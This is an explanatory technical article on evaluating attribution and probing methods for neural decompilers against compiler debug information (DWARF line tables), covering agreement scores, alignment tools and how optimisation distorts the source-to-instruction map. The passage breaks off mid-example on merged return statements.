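# Checking interpretability methods for code models against compilers and other outside references

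## Attribution, probing and the need for an outside reference

Attribution methods and probes are two common tools of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. Probes are small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's internal states. Both are hard to check because nobody has an independent account of what a large network did with its input. Networks that work on computer programs are a partial exception, because compilers and other programming tools can record how the parts of a program relate to one another, and researchers can compare an attribution or a probe with that record.

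A small constructed case shows the idea. A programmer writes the line `total = price + tax;` in the language C. A compiler translates it into instructions for the processor, and with almost no rewriting for speed the result might look like this:

```
mov  edx, [price]
mov  eax, [tax]
add  eax, edx
mov  [total], eax
```

Suppose four instructions in a compiled function load a price, load a tax, add them and store the sum. A neural decompiler, a network that turns machine code back into source code, reads the whole function and writes `sum = a + b;` for these instructions. (Variable names usually do not survive compilation, so the network has to guess them.) An attribution method then highlights four instructions as the basis for that line: the two loads, the addition, and a comparison from the next line of the program. The compiler's own records list the two loads, the addition and the store,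 so three of the four highlighted instructions match. This match alone does not establish that the decompiler works from roughly the right evidence.

Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and assembly is a readable notation for those instructions. Most compilers can also rewrite a program to make it faster. The optimisation level sets how much they rewrite, from O0 (the least) to O3 (aggressive rewriting). O0 switches off most discretionary rewriting but leaves some transformations in place (*Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization*, 2026). A code model is a neural network trained on source code, machine code or both. It reads its input as tokens, short pieces such as a register name or a bracket, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. A generative code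 model writes its output one token at a time, and at each step computes a score for every token it could write next.

*Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) defines neural decompilers as machine learning models that reconstruct source code from an executable program. Some start from assembly, while others clean up the output of a conventional decompiler. They make mistakes. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on improving such models, shows a model omitting a break condition that the original function needs to work. Correct output can also differ in form from the original source, since neural decompilers may restructure control flow or rewrite code more idiomatically, as *Faultless* (2026) notes. This complicates comparison with the compiler's record, which describes lines of the original source, because someone first has to match the decompiler's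 line to an original one.

### Attribution methods

An attribution assigns a number to each part of the input to explain a single score, usually the score of one output token. Explaining a whole line of C therefore takes one attribution per output token and a rule for combining them. The main families of attribution methods compute these numbers differently.

Attention weights take the least computation to obtain. Most current language models are transformers, which contain components called attention heads. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it has access to, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A large weight on a token is not enough to show that the model used it, because the token's contribution also depends on the size of the vector that the weight multiplies. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based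 Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and methods that correct for it, and reports that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also warns that attention patterns can mislead.

Gradient times input scores a token by multiplying each number in its embedding by the gradient for that number and summing the results. The gradient measures how much the output score would change if the number changed slightly, so the method fails where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient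 is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x alone moved the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information (for text, often an all-zero embedding). It adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

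Here F is the network's score and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual input). In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in F. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

Removal methods delete a token, or replace it with something neutral, and measure how far the model's score falls. This is close to what most people mean when they say the model "used" a token, but it can miss redundant evidence. If two instructions carry the same information, deleting only one may not change the score.

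Shapley values deal with this by considering every order in which the features could arrive. The idea comes from the theory of sharing costs among players in a cooperative game. With M features, the value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big]$$

where R runs over all orderings, S_R is the set of features that come before i, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are present. Exact computation is hopeless for long inputs, so implementations sample. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on trivial functions. Sundararajan and colleagues take min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight path x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Under Shapley, whichever variable arrives second completes the change, and each gets one half. The paper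 calls the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

The same problem occurs in larger models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path, or what it means for a feature to be absent. Someone who runs three methods on a decompiler may therefore get three different sets of highlighted instructions and be unable to tell from the methods alone which one to believe.

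### Probes and interventions

Probing tests what information a network's internal states contain. The researcher collects these states for many inputs, labels each input with some property (such as whether an instruction sits inside a loop), and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the state. High accuracy on new inputs means that the states contain information about the property. But the probe may also have learned the task itself, so researchers compare its accuracy with that on control tasks that have arbitrary labels.

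Even a fair and accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, and others in which probes detected features that the network did not use for its prediction.

Researchers test whether a model uses an input or an internal state by changing it and checking whether the output changes. Ablation replaces a component's activity with zeros, an average or noise. Activation patching copies a state from one run into another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying one internal state from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from Italy to France, so the prediction depends on information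 in that state. A similar test for the decompiler would run it on the function above and on a version that subtracts, then copy the state at the arithmetic instruction from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes from minus to plus, the model was using that state.

Interventions provide the most direct evidence available, but they have faults. Replacing a component's output with zeros or noise can push a network into states it never enters in normal operation. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing output, which makes the ablated component look less important than it was.

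### Program, model and report

The decompiler example involves three different things. The first is the program's own dependencies. The compiler turned the line `total = price + tax;` into those four instructions, which is true regardless of any neural network. The second is the part of the input that the model relies on when it writes `sum = a + b;`, which could be those instructions, something else, or both. The third is the list of scores that the attribution method reports.

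An external reference is a record of how parts of a program relate, or what properties they have, made without consulting the network under study. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network relied on. An agreement score compares the explanation only with the reference, not with the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, raises this objection to a similar practice in image recognition, where researchers score attributions by whether they fall on the labelled object. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) similarly separates two meanings of "ground truth": the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction.

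Suppose the decompiler in the example relies on the four instructions. If the method highlights them, its output matches the reference and the score is high because the method has correctly identified what the decompiler uses. If the method highlights something else, perhaps because the gradient happens to be flat, the score is low because of an error in the method.

The score is also low when the method is right and the model has taken a shortcut. Suppose the function later prints the text "price including tax". A decompiler trained on many shop programs might guess the addition from that text and make little use of the arithmetic. A faithful attribution would then highlight the text, and it would be marked wrong when checked against the compiler's record. The worry is realistic for decompilers. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) stresses the need to distinguish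 evidence recovered from the binary from metadata supplied alongside it. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) names the general difficulty, which is that a poor score alone does not show whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

High scores can also be accidental. The decompiler might rely on the printed text while the method highlights the arithmetic, for instance because it tends to select instructions whose relative position is similar to that of the output line. With little optimisation, machine code follows the order of the source fairly closely, so position alone will often identify instructions close to the correct ones.

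There is experimental evidence that agreement with a reference does not always go with faithfulness to a model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of Shapley values that differ in how they treat absent features. The "observational" version fills them in based on the present features, while the "interventional" version fills them in independently of the present features. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people without using body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, but the observational version gave it some because it correlates with waist circumference and the other features that the model did use.

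The observational version spreads credit to features the model ignores, which is plainly a mistake by the standard of faithfulness. But it recovered more of the true genes than the interventional version in a test with an external reference, which used gene-expression data and a drug response simulated from 40 causal genes out of 1,000. The interventional version did far better on loan applications, where the test measured how fast a model's predicted risk of default fell as the top-ranked features were reset to their averages. These were simple models on tabular data, and it is unclear how large the effect would be in a transformer reading assembly. The effect comes from correlation between inputs, which is certainly present in assembly because neighbouring instructions tend to occur together.

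Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue against testing faithfulness with human-provided gold labels, because such labels encode what a model ought to do. The argument mostly applies to a compiler's record too, even though the record is not a human opinion. It shows what a correct translation depends on, but a model may reach the right output another way. Agreement with the record alone therefore does not seem enough to establish faithfulness. It can still support a case for faithfulness if an intervention separately shows that the model's output changes with the instructions in question. *Position* (2024), which is sceptical of ground-truth evaluation outside tightly controlled settings, observes that a mismatch may expose bad model behaviour that is interesting in itself.

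### Human judgement and deletion tests

Researchers more often evaluate explanations in two other ways, one of which is to ask people. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), participants rated six examples of attributions for code models on how faithful and how useful they seemed. Such ratings are informative about usefulness, but the faithfulness ratings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. People can't judge faithfulness itself unless they already know what the model relied on, in which case they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would perform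 better even though every explanation would be false.

Deletion tests, by contrast, do involve the model. The researcher keeps only the highly scored parts of the input and checks whether the model still produces the output (sufficiency), or deletes those parts and checks whether it no longer does (comprehensiveness). These tests bear directly on faithfulness and need no outside reference, but their results are hard to interpret. An input with parts deleted, such as a function missing its `add` instruction, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model can fail to produce the output for reasons unrelated to the deleted content. The model can also still produce the output when it should not. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that language models could still produce plausible text after the deletion by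 drawing on what they had memorised in training. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of an unnatural input, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

Madsen and colleagues count attribution scores as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs with that kind of intervention. Most existing code models would not meet the training condition for arbitrary deletions.

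*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) combined interventions with a reference known in advance to test SHAP (a widely used way of approximating Shapley values), integrated gradients and gradient times input on internal features of a language model. The reference came from pairs of texts that differed only in a piece of sentiment that had been inserted or deleted. Attribution scored 0.792 at picking out inserted sentiment, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.520 for deletions. If this carries over to code, attribution would be unreliable for explaining a model's reaction to something missing, such as an absent bounds check. Xie and Al-Moubayed also say that agreement between attribution methods should not replace causal tests.

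### Why code has references to offer

For most inputs, an external reference does not exist or takes a lot of work to produce. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) notes that real-world settings have no oracle to supply the true explanation. If a network translates a French novel, no record links each English phrase to the French words behind it unless annotators make one, and annotators disagree. Researchers can build artificial tasks in which they plant the relevant features themselves, but these tasks are less like the inputs that people care about.

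Code is unusual because software tools routinely produce much of the outside reference needed to check an interpretability method. A compiler translates source code into machine code by a fixed procedure and can record in a line table which source line each instruction came from. A parser turns a source file into a syntax tree that shows how its expressions nest. Program analysis can identify which statements may affect a given variable, and an execution trace lists the values that the variable took. When programmers fix a bug, the project's history shows which lines they changed. Apart from the bug fixes, these records are easy to produce for large numbers of ordinary programs. The tools don't use the neural network's output, so the network's errors cannot affect the reference.

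The records also have errors and gaps. *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* describes conditional branches that remain in an optimised program after losing every link to a source condition. It also describes how common compilers handle macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands into several lines of code. These compilers assign every expanded token to the single place where the programmer invoked the macro. If an attribution correctly separated those tokens, the record would contain nothing to match it.

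## How a compiler links source lines to machine instructions

Compilers add debug information to a program to link its machine code to its source. When the program crashes, the processor can supply only a machine-code address, and the programmer needs this information to find the corresponding source line. *How to update debug info in compiler transformations* (Prantl and Kumar, 2020) lists debuggers, profilers and coverage tools as the users of this data. Debug information was not designed for checking neural networks, and some of its conventions make sense only for a person stepping through a program in a debugger.

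### From the parser to the line table

The link starts in the parser, which knows the line and column of whatever it is reading. The compiler collects line numbers for variables and functions at this stage, and semantic analysis then adds details such as their types, according to *Introduction to the DWARF debugging format*. Next, the compiler translates the program into intermediate code, a simplified notation in which it does most of its rewriting. In LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler, each intermediate instruction can point to a location record. If the line `total = price + tax;` from the earlier example sits at line 22 of its file, its intermediate code might look like this (constructed and simplified):

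```
%1 = load price        !dbg !14
%2 = load tax          !dbg !15
%3 = add %1, %2        !dbg !16
     store %3, total   !dbg !17

!14 = !DILocation(line: 22, column: 13, scope: !5)
!15 = !DILocation(line: 22, column: 21, scope: !5)
!16 = !DILocation(line: 22, column: 19, scope: !5)
!17 = !DILocation(line: 22, column: 11, scope: !5)
```

All four instructions have the same line number but different column numbers. The addition has the column of the plus sign, and the store has the column of the equals sign. The scope identifies the enclosing function or block.

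Every later stage that moves, merges or deletes instructions must also handle their locations. *How to Update Debug Info*, the LLVM project's guide for programmers who write such stages, includes the rule that an instruction keeps its location if it stays in its basic block (a run of instructions that the processor enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom). Missing or wrong locations from these stages are the main weakness of the record in optimised programs.

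The compiler then generates assembly and marks each change of source position with a directive. For example, `.loc 1 22 19` means file 1, line 22, column 19. The assembler, which turns assembly into machine code, uses these directives to build the line table in the finished file. On Unix-like systems, this table and the rest of the debug information are usually in DWARF format. Version 5 is the published standard (DWARF Committee, 2017), and version 6 was still labelled "working draft" on 27 April 2026 (DWARF Committee, 2026).

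Conceptually, the line table is a large matrix with one row for each machine instruction. These are the columns that matter most here:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| address | the position of the instruction in the machine code |
| file, line, column | the source position, with lines numbered from 1 |
| is_stmt | whether the instruction is a recommended place for a breakpoint |
| discriminator | a number that separates blocks of instructions with the same file, line and column |

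The full matrix, with one row per instruction, would take up too much space, so the compiler drops each row whose file, line, column and discriminator match those of the row before. It encodes the remaining rows as a compact program for a simple virtual machine, and a debugger runs that program to recover the rows. An instruction without its own row belongs to the last row before it, so anyone who reads the table as a plain list of address and line pairs will miss most of the instructions.

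A debugger needs one good stopping place per line, so the compiler may set the is_stmt flag on only one of several rows for that line. The other rows still link their instructions to source. A program that kept only the flagged rows would leave gaps, and if it filled each gap from the preceding flagged row, it would assign some instructions to the wrong line.

The compiler assigns line 0 to an instruction that it could not attribute to any source line. *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* shows a compiled macro in which every instruction of one condition carries the position 14:5, where the programmer invoked the macro, while the instructions of the next condition carry line 0. The line 0 instructions also come from the programmer's source, so line 0 is better treated as missing data than as evidence that no source line produced the instruction.

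### What else debug information records

Variables have separate entries in DWARF. Each entry can give the variable's name, type and location, which may be an address, a position on the stack or a register. Types have entries too, such as one for a 32-bit integer type called `int`.

When a compiler inlines a function, it replaces a call to the function with a copy of the function's body. The copied instructions keep the line numbers of the function they came from, and an extra field, which LLVM calls `inlinedAt`, records the position of the original call. Each copied instruction can therefore reasonably be matched to either of two source lines. For a decompiler that is supposed to reproduce the calling function, the line with the call is usually the better choice, but the line table alone gives only the line in the inlined function.

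The line table only locates the machine code for a source line, and has no information on references to variables, literal values or functions. Eager (2024) explained this in *DWARF problem with Debugging Information* to a student who was training a neural decompiler and had found no table entry at the instruction that used the text argument of a `printf` call. DWARF describes variables in their own entries, but mostly does not describe literals. A reference built from the line table can therefore support the claim that an instruction came from line 22, but showing that its operand is the variable `price` requires matching the operand against the variable entries.

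Even the link to a line is sometimes a matter of convention. In *Beyond the C*, Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt (2022) ask which assembly lines belong to a variable declaration, and which part of the source belongs to the instructions that set up and clean up a function's stack space. They call this the attribution problem, using "attribution" in a different sense from the attribution methods discussed here. A compiler typically assigns the set-up code to the line with the function's opening brace. This is convenient for setting breakpoints, but it would be odd to mark down an explanation for not connecting the brace with an instruction that saves a register.

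### Building the reference

The first step is to compile the program with debug information switched on, usually with the flag `-g`. This is difficult for large collections of real software. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *Decompile-Bench* that a substantial proportion of projects ignore compiler flags supplied through environment variables. They built a modified version of Clang that forces the debug flag and the chosen optimisation level, and redirected every compiler call to it.

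The researcher then reads the expanded line table and builds a matrix M with one row for each source line and one column for each machine instruction:

$$M_{\ell i} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the table links instruction } i \text{ to line } \ell\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One source line usually maps to several instructions. An instruction can also map to several lines, because the table may hold more than one row for the same address, but some display tools print only one of them. Column numbers could be used in the same way to link each source token to its own instructions, for example the plus sign to the addition.

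The matrix refers to instructions, but the model reads tokens, and an instruction such as `mov eax, [tax]` may take six or more of them. The researcher can assign each token the source line of its instruction, or add up the attribution scores of the tokens within each instruction. Adding up the scores tends to give longer instructions higher totals, even if the method scores every token the same. A researcher who compares the scores with an even spread must therefore specify whether it is even over tokens or over instructions.

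Some models also read text that a matrix over the assembly does not cover. *ASAP* (2026) describes a model that refines a conventional decompiler's pseudocode using the assembly. Zeroing or shuffling the assembly tokens substantially reduced its performance, which suggests that it used both inputs. For such a model, the pseudocode needs its own mapping.

Next, the researcher removes the debug information from the model's input. Otherwise the model could read off the variable names, or even the line numbers. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recovering names and types from machine code, uses two builds of each program. The build with debug symbols supplies the answers, and the model receives only the stripped one.

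Some code models are trained on the line table itself, and stripping debug information from the test input does not remove what they learned from it. *Locate, Then Reason* (2026) uses a training method called InsnAlign, which takes two builds of the same function and teaches a network to give similar internal representations to instructions from the same source line. The network needs DWARF only during training. *Self-Constructed Context Decompilation with Fined-grained Alignment Enhancement* (2024) likewise fine-tunes a decompiler on pairs of assembly and source statements taken from debug information. The line table is still an external reference for these models, since it does not depend on their output. But good agreement with it would be less surprising, because the training rewarded something close to that.

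Finally, the researcher runs the model, computes an attribution for each output line, and compares it with the matching row of M. Every choice along the way is worth publishing. In *The Inconvenient Truths of Ground Truth for Binary Analysis*, Alves-Foss and Venugopal examined more than 50 papers on the analysis of compiled programs and found that many did not explain how they obtained their ground truth. In one project that detected where functions begin and end, the evaluation script counted any function length that was too short as correct, and neither the paper nor the documentation mentioned this. Alves-Foss and Venugopal suspect this rule was a workaround for a difference between compilers, since Intel's compiler counts the padding after a function as part of the function and GCC does not.

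### Agreement scores

Let a_i be the attribution on instruction i for one source line ℓ. Some methods produce negative numbers, so the researcher first takes absolute values or drops the negative ones, a choice that can change the result. The simplest agreement score is the share of attribution that falls on the mapped instructions:

$$\text{share}_\ell = \frac{\sum_i M_{\ell i}\, a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

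Precision at k is the fraction of the k highest-scoring instructions that M links to the line. A natural choice for k is the number of mapped instructions, because a perfect ranking then scores 1.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen mapped instruction has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmapped one, with ties counting as half. If P is the set of mapped instructions and N the set of unmapped ones, then

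$$\mathrm{AUC}_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N}\Big[\mathbf{1}(a_i > a_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = a_j)\Big]$$

A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

A constructed example shows how the scores differ. A function has four source lines and twelve instructions. The line table links line 1 to instructions 1–3, line 2 to 4–6, line 3 to 7–10 and line 4 to 11–12. An attribution method explains the model's output for line 3 and produces these numbers, which sum to 1:

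| Instruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The four instructions of line 3 receive 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.55. An even spread over all twelve instructions would give them 4/12, or 0.33, so the ratio is 1.65. Instructions 7, 8, 6 and 9 have the four highest scores, and three of them come from line 3, so precision at 4 is 0.75. Pairing each mapped instruction with each unmapped one gives 4 × 8 = 32 pairs. The mapped instruction scores higher in 29 of them, so the AUC is 0.91.

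The same attribution can thus look mediocre or excellent depending on the score. The share is sensitive to the many small amounts that attribution methods spread across the input, whereas the AUC depends only on the order of the amounts. If the method had instead put the whole 0.55 on instruction 7 and nothing on 8, 9 and 10, the share would still be 0.55, but precision at 4 and the AUC would both drop to 0.25, which is well below chance for the AUC. Yet that attribution might be right, because the model may need only the addition to write a plus sign. In that case, the AUC would be low because the attribution left out instructions that the model didn't use.

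The maximum ratio to an even spread depends on how many instructions a line has. A perfect attribution scores 3 for line 3 (1 divided by 4/12) but 6 for line 4, which has only two instructions. Averaging the ratios over a whole function therefore gives more weight to lines with few instructions. An even spread is also a weak baseline, because a guess from position alone would link the third of four lines to instructions 7–9 and earn a share of 1.

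If the compiler had given instruction 6 line 0, the researcher could count it as unmapped, which leaves the share at 0.55, or exclude it, which raises the share to 0.64 (0.55/0.86) and the ratio to 1.76. Excluding such instructions seems more defensible, since the record contains no information about them, but then the score covers less of the program. A study that excludes them should also report how many it dropped.

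### When the model writes different source code

A neural decompiler writes its own source code, and M has no rows for that code. In the price and tax example, M has a row for the programmer's `total = price + tax;` but none for the model's `sum = a + b;`. Those two lines are easy to match, but a model may also split a line in two, turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop, or write something wrong that matches no line in the original.

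One remedy is to score the tokens of the original source instead of the model's own output. The researcher gives the model the machine code and the original source up to some point, for instance `total = price`, and computes an attribution for the probability of the next original token, `+`. Every token then has a known source line, and different models are easy to compare because they are scored on the same text.

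The drawback is that this explains an output the model might never have produced. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 per cent, the attribution explains that 1 per cent and leaves out why the model gave another token a higher probability. The model can also use the original text before the token, which contains names such as `price` that the compiler normally removes from the machine code. Given `total = price`, a model could predict a plus sign without using any instruction. If the researcher then divides the attribution only among the instructions, some could look important even though the instructions together hardly affected the prediction. It would help to report how much of the total attribution falls on the instructions, and to replace the names with placeholders such as VAR1, as Won and colleagues do in their benchmark for a different purpose.

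The other remedy is to keep the model's own text and work out which parts of it correspond to the original. Dramko and colleagues built a tool for this called CodeAlign. It takes two functions and produces an equivalence alignment, which is a set of pairs of operations, one from each function, that have the same result for every input. (An operation here is something like an addition or a function call in the source code, not a machine instruction.)

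No algorithm can decide this kind of equivalence for all programs, so CodeAlign uses a stricter condition that it can check. It first rewrites both functions so that they assign each variable at most once. It then pairs two operations if they have the same operator, their inputs already pair up in the same order, and they run under the same conditions. In the example, the two additions pair up once CodeAlign has paired `price` with `a` and `tax` with `b`. In a loop, a variable's value can depend on its value in the previous iteration, so CodeAlign uses induction. It assumes that two loop variables are equal at the start of an iteration and tries to prove that they are equal at the end.

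Dramko and colleagues illustrate this with a function that walks through a linked list and returns the highest status it finds. A model's version calls the same helper functions and moves through the list correctly, but uses a single variable, `match`, for both the current status and the highest so far. It therefore compares `match` with itself and always returns the status of the last item. CodeAlign pairs the operations that handle memory and step through the list across the two versions, but leaves the faulty comparison and assignment unpaired. CodeBERTScore, which measures code similarity, gives the faulty function 0.905.

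Dramko and colleagues designed CodeAlign to measure how correct a decompiler is. Using it to check attributions would also require tracing each operation in the model's text to its partner in the original, then to a source line, and then through the line table to the machine instructions. This gives the model's own text a reference, but only where that text is correct. For example, the comparison of `match` with itself has no partner, so it has no row in M, although a reverse engineer might particularly want to know what led the model to write it. The score would therefore cover only attributions for correct output, and it could easily be higher than a score for everything the model wrote.

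CodeAlign can also fail to match correct code with its counterpart. *Faultless*, a later paper by Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, describes CodeAlign as very brittle when two functions differ in small ways that do not affect their behaviour. The paper introduces a tool, also called Faultless, that executes both functions on symbols instead of actual numbers. The tool builds a formula for each value that a function returns, writes to lasting memory or passes to another function, then uses an automated solver to check whether the two functions' formulas always agree. For a loop, it executes the body with symbols that represent an arbitrary iteration. On a dataset of realistic functions, 90.1 per cent of the checks took less than a second.

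Faultless gives one verdict for the whole function, either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", and does not list matching operations. It does pair up function calls and loop variables during the check, and a researcher could perhaps use these pairs as fixed points and match the lines between them by hand or by simple rules. It is easier to use Faultless as a filter, so that the attribution study includes only functions the model decompiled correctly. The filter is imperfect because Faultless ignores the order of function calls, so it accepts a function that prints "b" and then "a" in place of one that prints "a" and then "b". The Faultless paper also acknowledges limitations that can lead the tool to accept functions with different outputs.

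Scoring the original tokens covers every line of the program, including those the model gets wrong, but it uses text the model may not have written itself. Aligning the model's output avoids this problem but drops whatever is wrong or unusually phrased. If an attribution method does well under one approach and badly under the other, the difference probably reflects how the text was treated more than the quality of the method.

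### Function pairs and stack layouts

Some researchers avoid line-level references. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt train their decompiler on whole functions because the correspondence between source and machine code is less ambiguous at that level. Tan and colleagues describe mappings taken directly from DWARF as incomplete, fragmented or out of order in real-world software once the compiler has optimised and inlined code. Their dataset, Decompile-Bench, therefore pairs each compiled function with one complete source function.

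Their algorithm still starts from the line table. For each compiled function, it collects the source lines that DWARF links to the function's instructions. It then parses the project to find the source functions that contain any of these lines, and picks the one that contains the most. For example, if DWARF lists 23 lines for a compiled function, 18 in `parse_header` and 5 in a small helper that the compiler inlined, the algorithm pairs the compiled function with `parse_header`.

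Tan and colleagues applied this to 3,961 repositories, each compiled at four optimisation levels, and obtained about 100 million compiled functions, far more than the roughly 5 million source functions in the projects. They removed functions that came from system or dependency headers (45 per cent), repeated matches to the same source function within a program (about 20 per cent), and near-duplicates across programs (32 per cent). About two million pairs remained. A decompiler fine-tuned on these pairs produced code that behaved like the original in tests 20 per cent more often than one fine-tuned on an earlier dataset, so the pairs seem good enough for training.

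Function pairs are less useful for checking attributions. They can show whether a model drew on the right function, but this hardly matters when the model sees only one function at a time. Choosing a single best match also discards the helper in the example above, although its instructions are still in the compiled function. A model that correctly used those instructions would appear to rely on code with no source. *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* (2026) presents BSCOUT, which lets several source functions contribute to one compiled function during training and gives more weight to the major ones, and this is closer to what a reference for attribution needs.

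Won and colleagues have a different objection to DWARF as the only ground truth, which concerns the names and types of variables. Their benchmark gives models the output of a conventional decompiler, which may not contain the same variables as the source. In their example, the programmer defined a structure with three fields and declared one variable of that type. DWARF describes that one variable, but without debug information the decompiler shows three, called `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14`. A model that has to match DWARF exactly would lose marks for labelling the three variables it was given.

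They solve this by matching variables by their position in memory. They decompile the version with debug symbols and record the name and type of the variable stored at every byte of a function's stack space, so a four-byte integer at positions 0 to 3 produces four entries. They then decompile the stripped version and use each variable's stack position to look up its original name and type. In the example, this matches all three variables to the structure they belong to.

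Won and colleagues also call direct use of DWARF redundant, because the decompiler already reads it when it processes the version with debug symbols. This argument is weaker, since any errors in the debug information can then pass through the decompiler into their own table. The method also depends on stack positions, and optimised programs keep many variables in registers. This may partly explain why the benchmark, before filtering, has 5.92 million variables for x86-64 at O0 but only 2.28 million at O1, while the number of functions falls much less, from 4.64 million to 3.99 million.

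The mismatch between source and decompiled variables remains a good objection, and it also applies to line-level references. If a model reads pseudocode, the reference has to link the original source to that pseudocode, but the line table links source only to machine code. The link from machine code to pseudocode depends on the conventional decompiler, which can merge several instructions into one expression or, as with the structure, split one variable into three.

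## What optimisation does to the link between source and machine code

The matrix M, which links source lines to machine instructions, is most reliable at O0. *Who's Debugging the Debuggers?* (Di Luna, Italiano and colleagues, 2020) found that a compiler with optimisation turned off translates every executable source line into at least one instruction. But most released software is optimised, and reverse engineers have to work with what was released. At higher optimisation levels, the compiler moves, merges, copies and deletes instructions. Some of these changes leave M correct but make it harder to use, while others make it incomplete or wrong.

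### What each transformation does to the map

Inlined instructions keep the line numbers of the function they came from, so one source line can have instructions in several places. DWARF also lists which address ranges came from each inlined function, but these ranges can contain errors. Di Luna and colleagues describe a case where GCC put an instruction from a loop in `main` into the range of an inlined function, `dm`, so the debugger showed line 14 of `main` as part of `dm`. A researcher who used the ranges to separate the caller's own instructions from inlined ones would wrongly assign this instruction to `dm`.

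Scheduling reorders nearby instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. Suppose the line `count = count + 1;` follows the price and tax line from the earlier example. A scheduled version might look like this (constructed):

```
mov  edx, [price]      line 22
mov  ecx, [count]      line 23
mov  eax, [tax]        line 22
add  ecx, 1            line 23
add  eax, edx          line 22
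mov  [count], ecx      line 23
mov  [total], eax      line 22
```

M still matches every instruction to the right line. But guessing from relative position alone would now be much less accurate, because the instructions of the two lines alternate. An attribution that agrees with M here is therefore less likely to do so because of position, which is one advantage of scheduling for the researcher.

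Moving an instruction further, into or out of a loop or branch, does more damage to the link between source and machine code. If a calculation inside a loop gives the same result every time, the compiler can hoist it, doing it once before the loop starts. It can also postpone a memory access until the loop has finished. Di Luna and colleagues found that Clang sometimes combined several postponed accesses from different lines and arbitrarily assigned the result one of their line numbers. In their example, the debugger stopped at a line inside a branch that never ran. The developers changed Clang to keep a line number only if all the combined accesses share it.

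Compilers also merge instructions that do the same work. If two lines both need `price + tax`, one addition can serve both. A GCC case from the same paper involves two return statements:

```
3    if (g_4)
4        return &g_4;
5    a = 0;
6    return &g_4;
```

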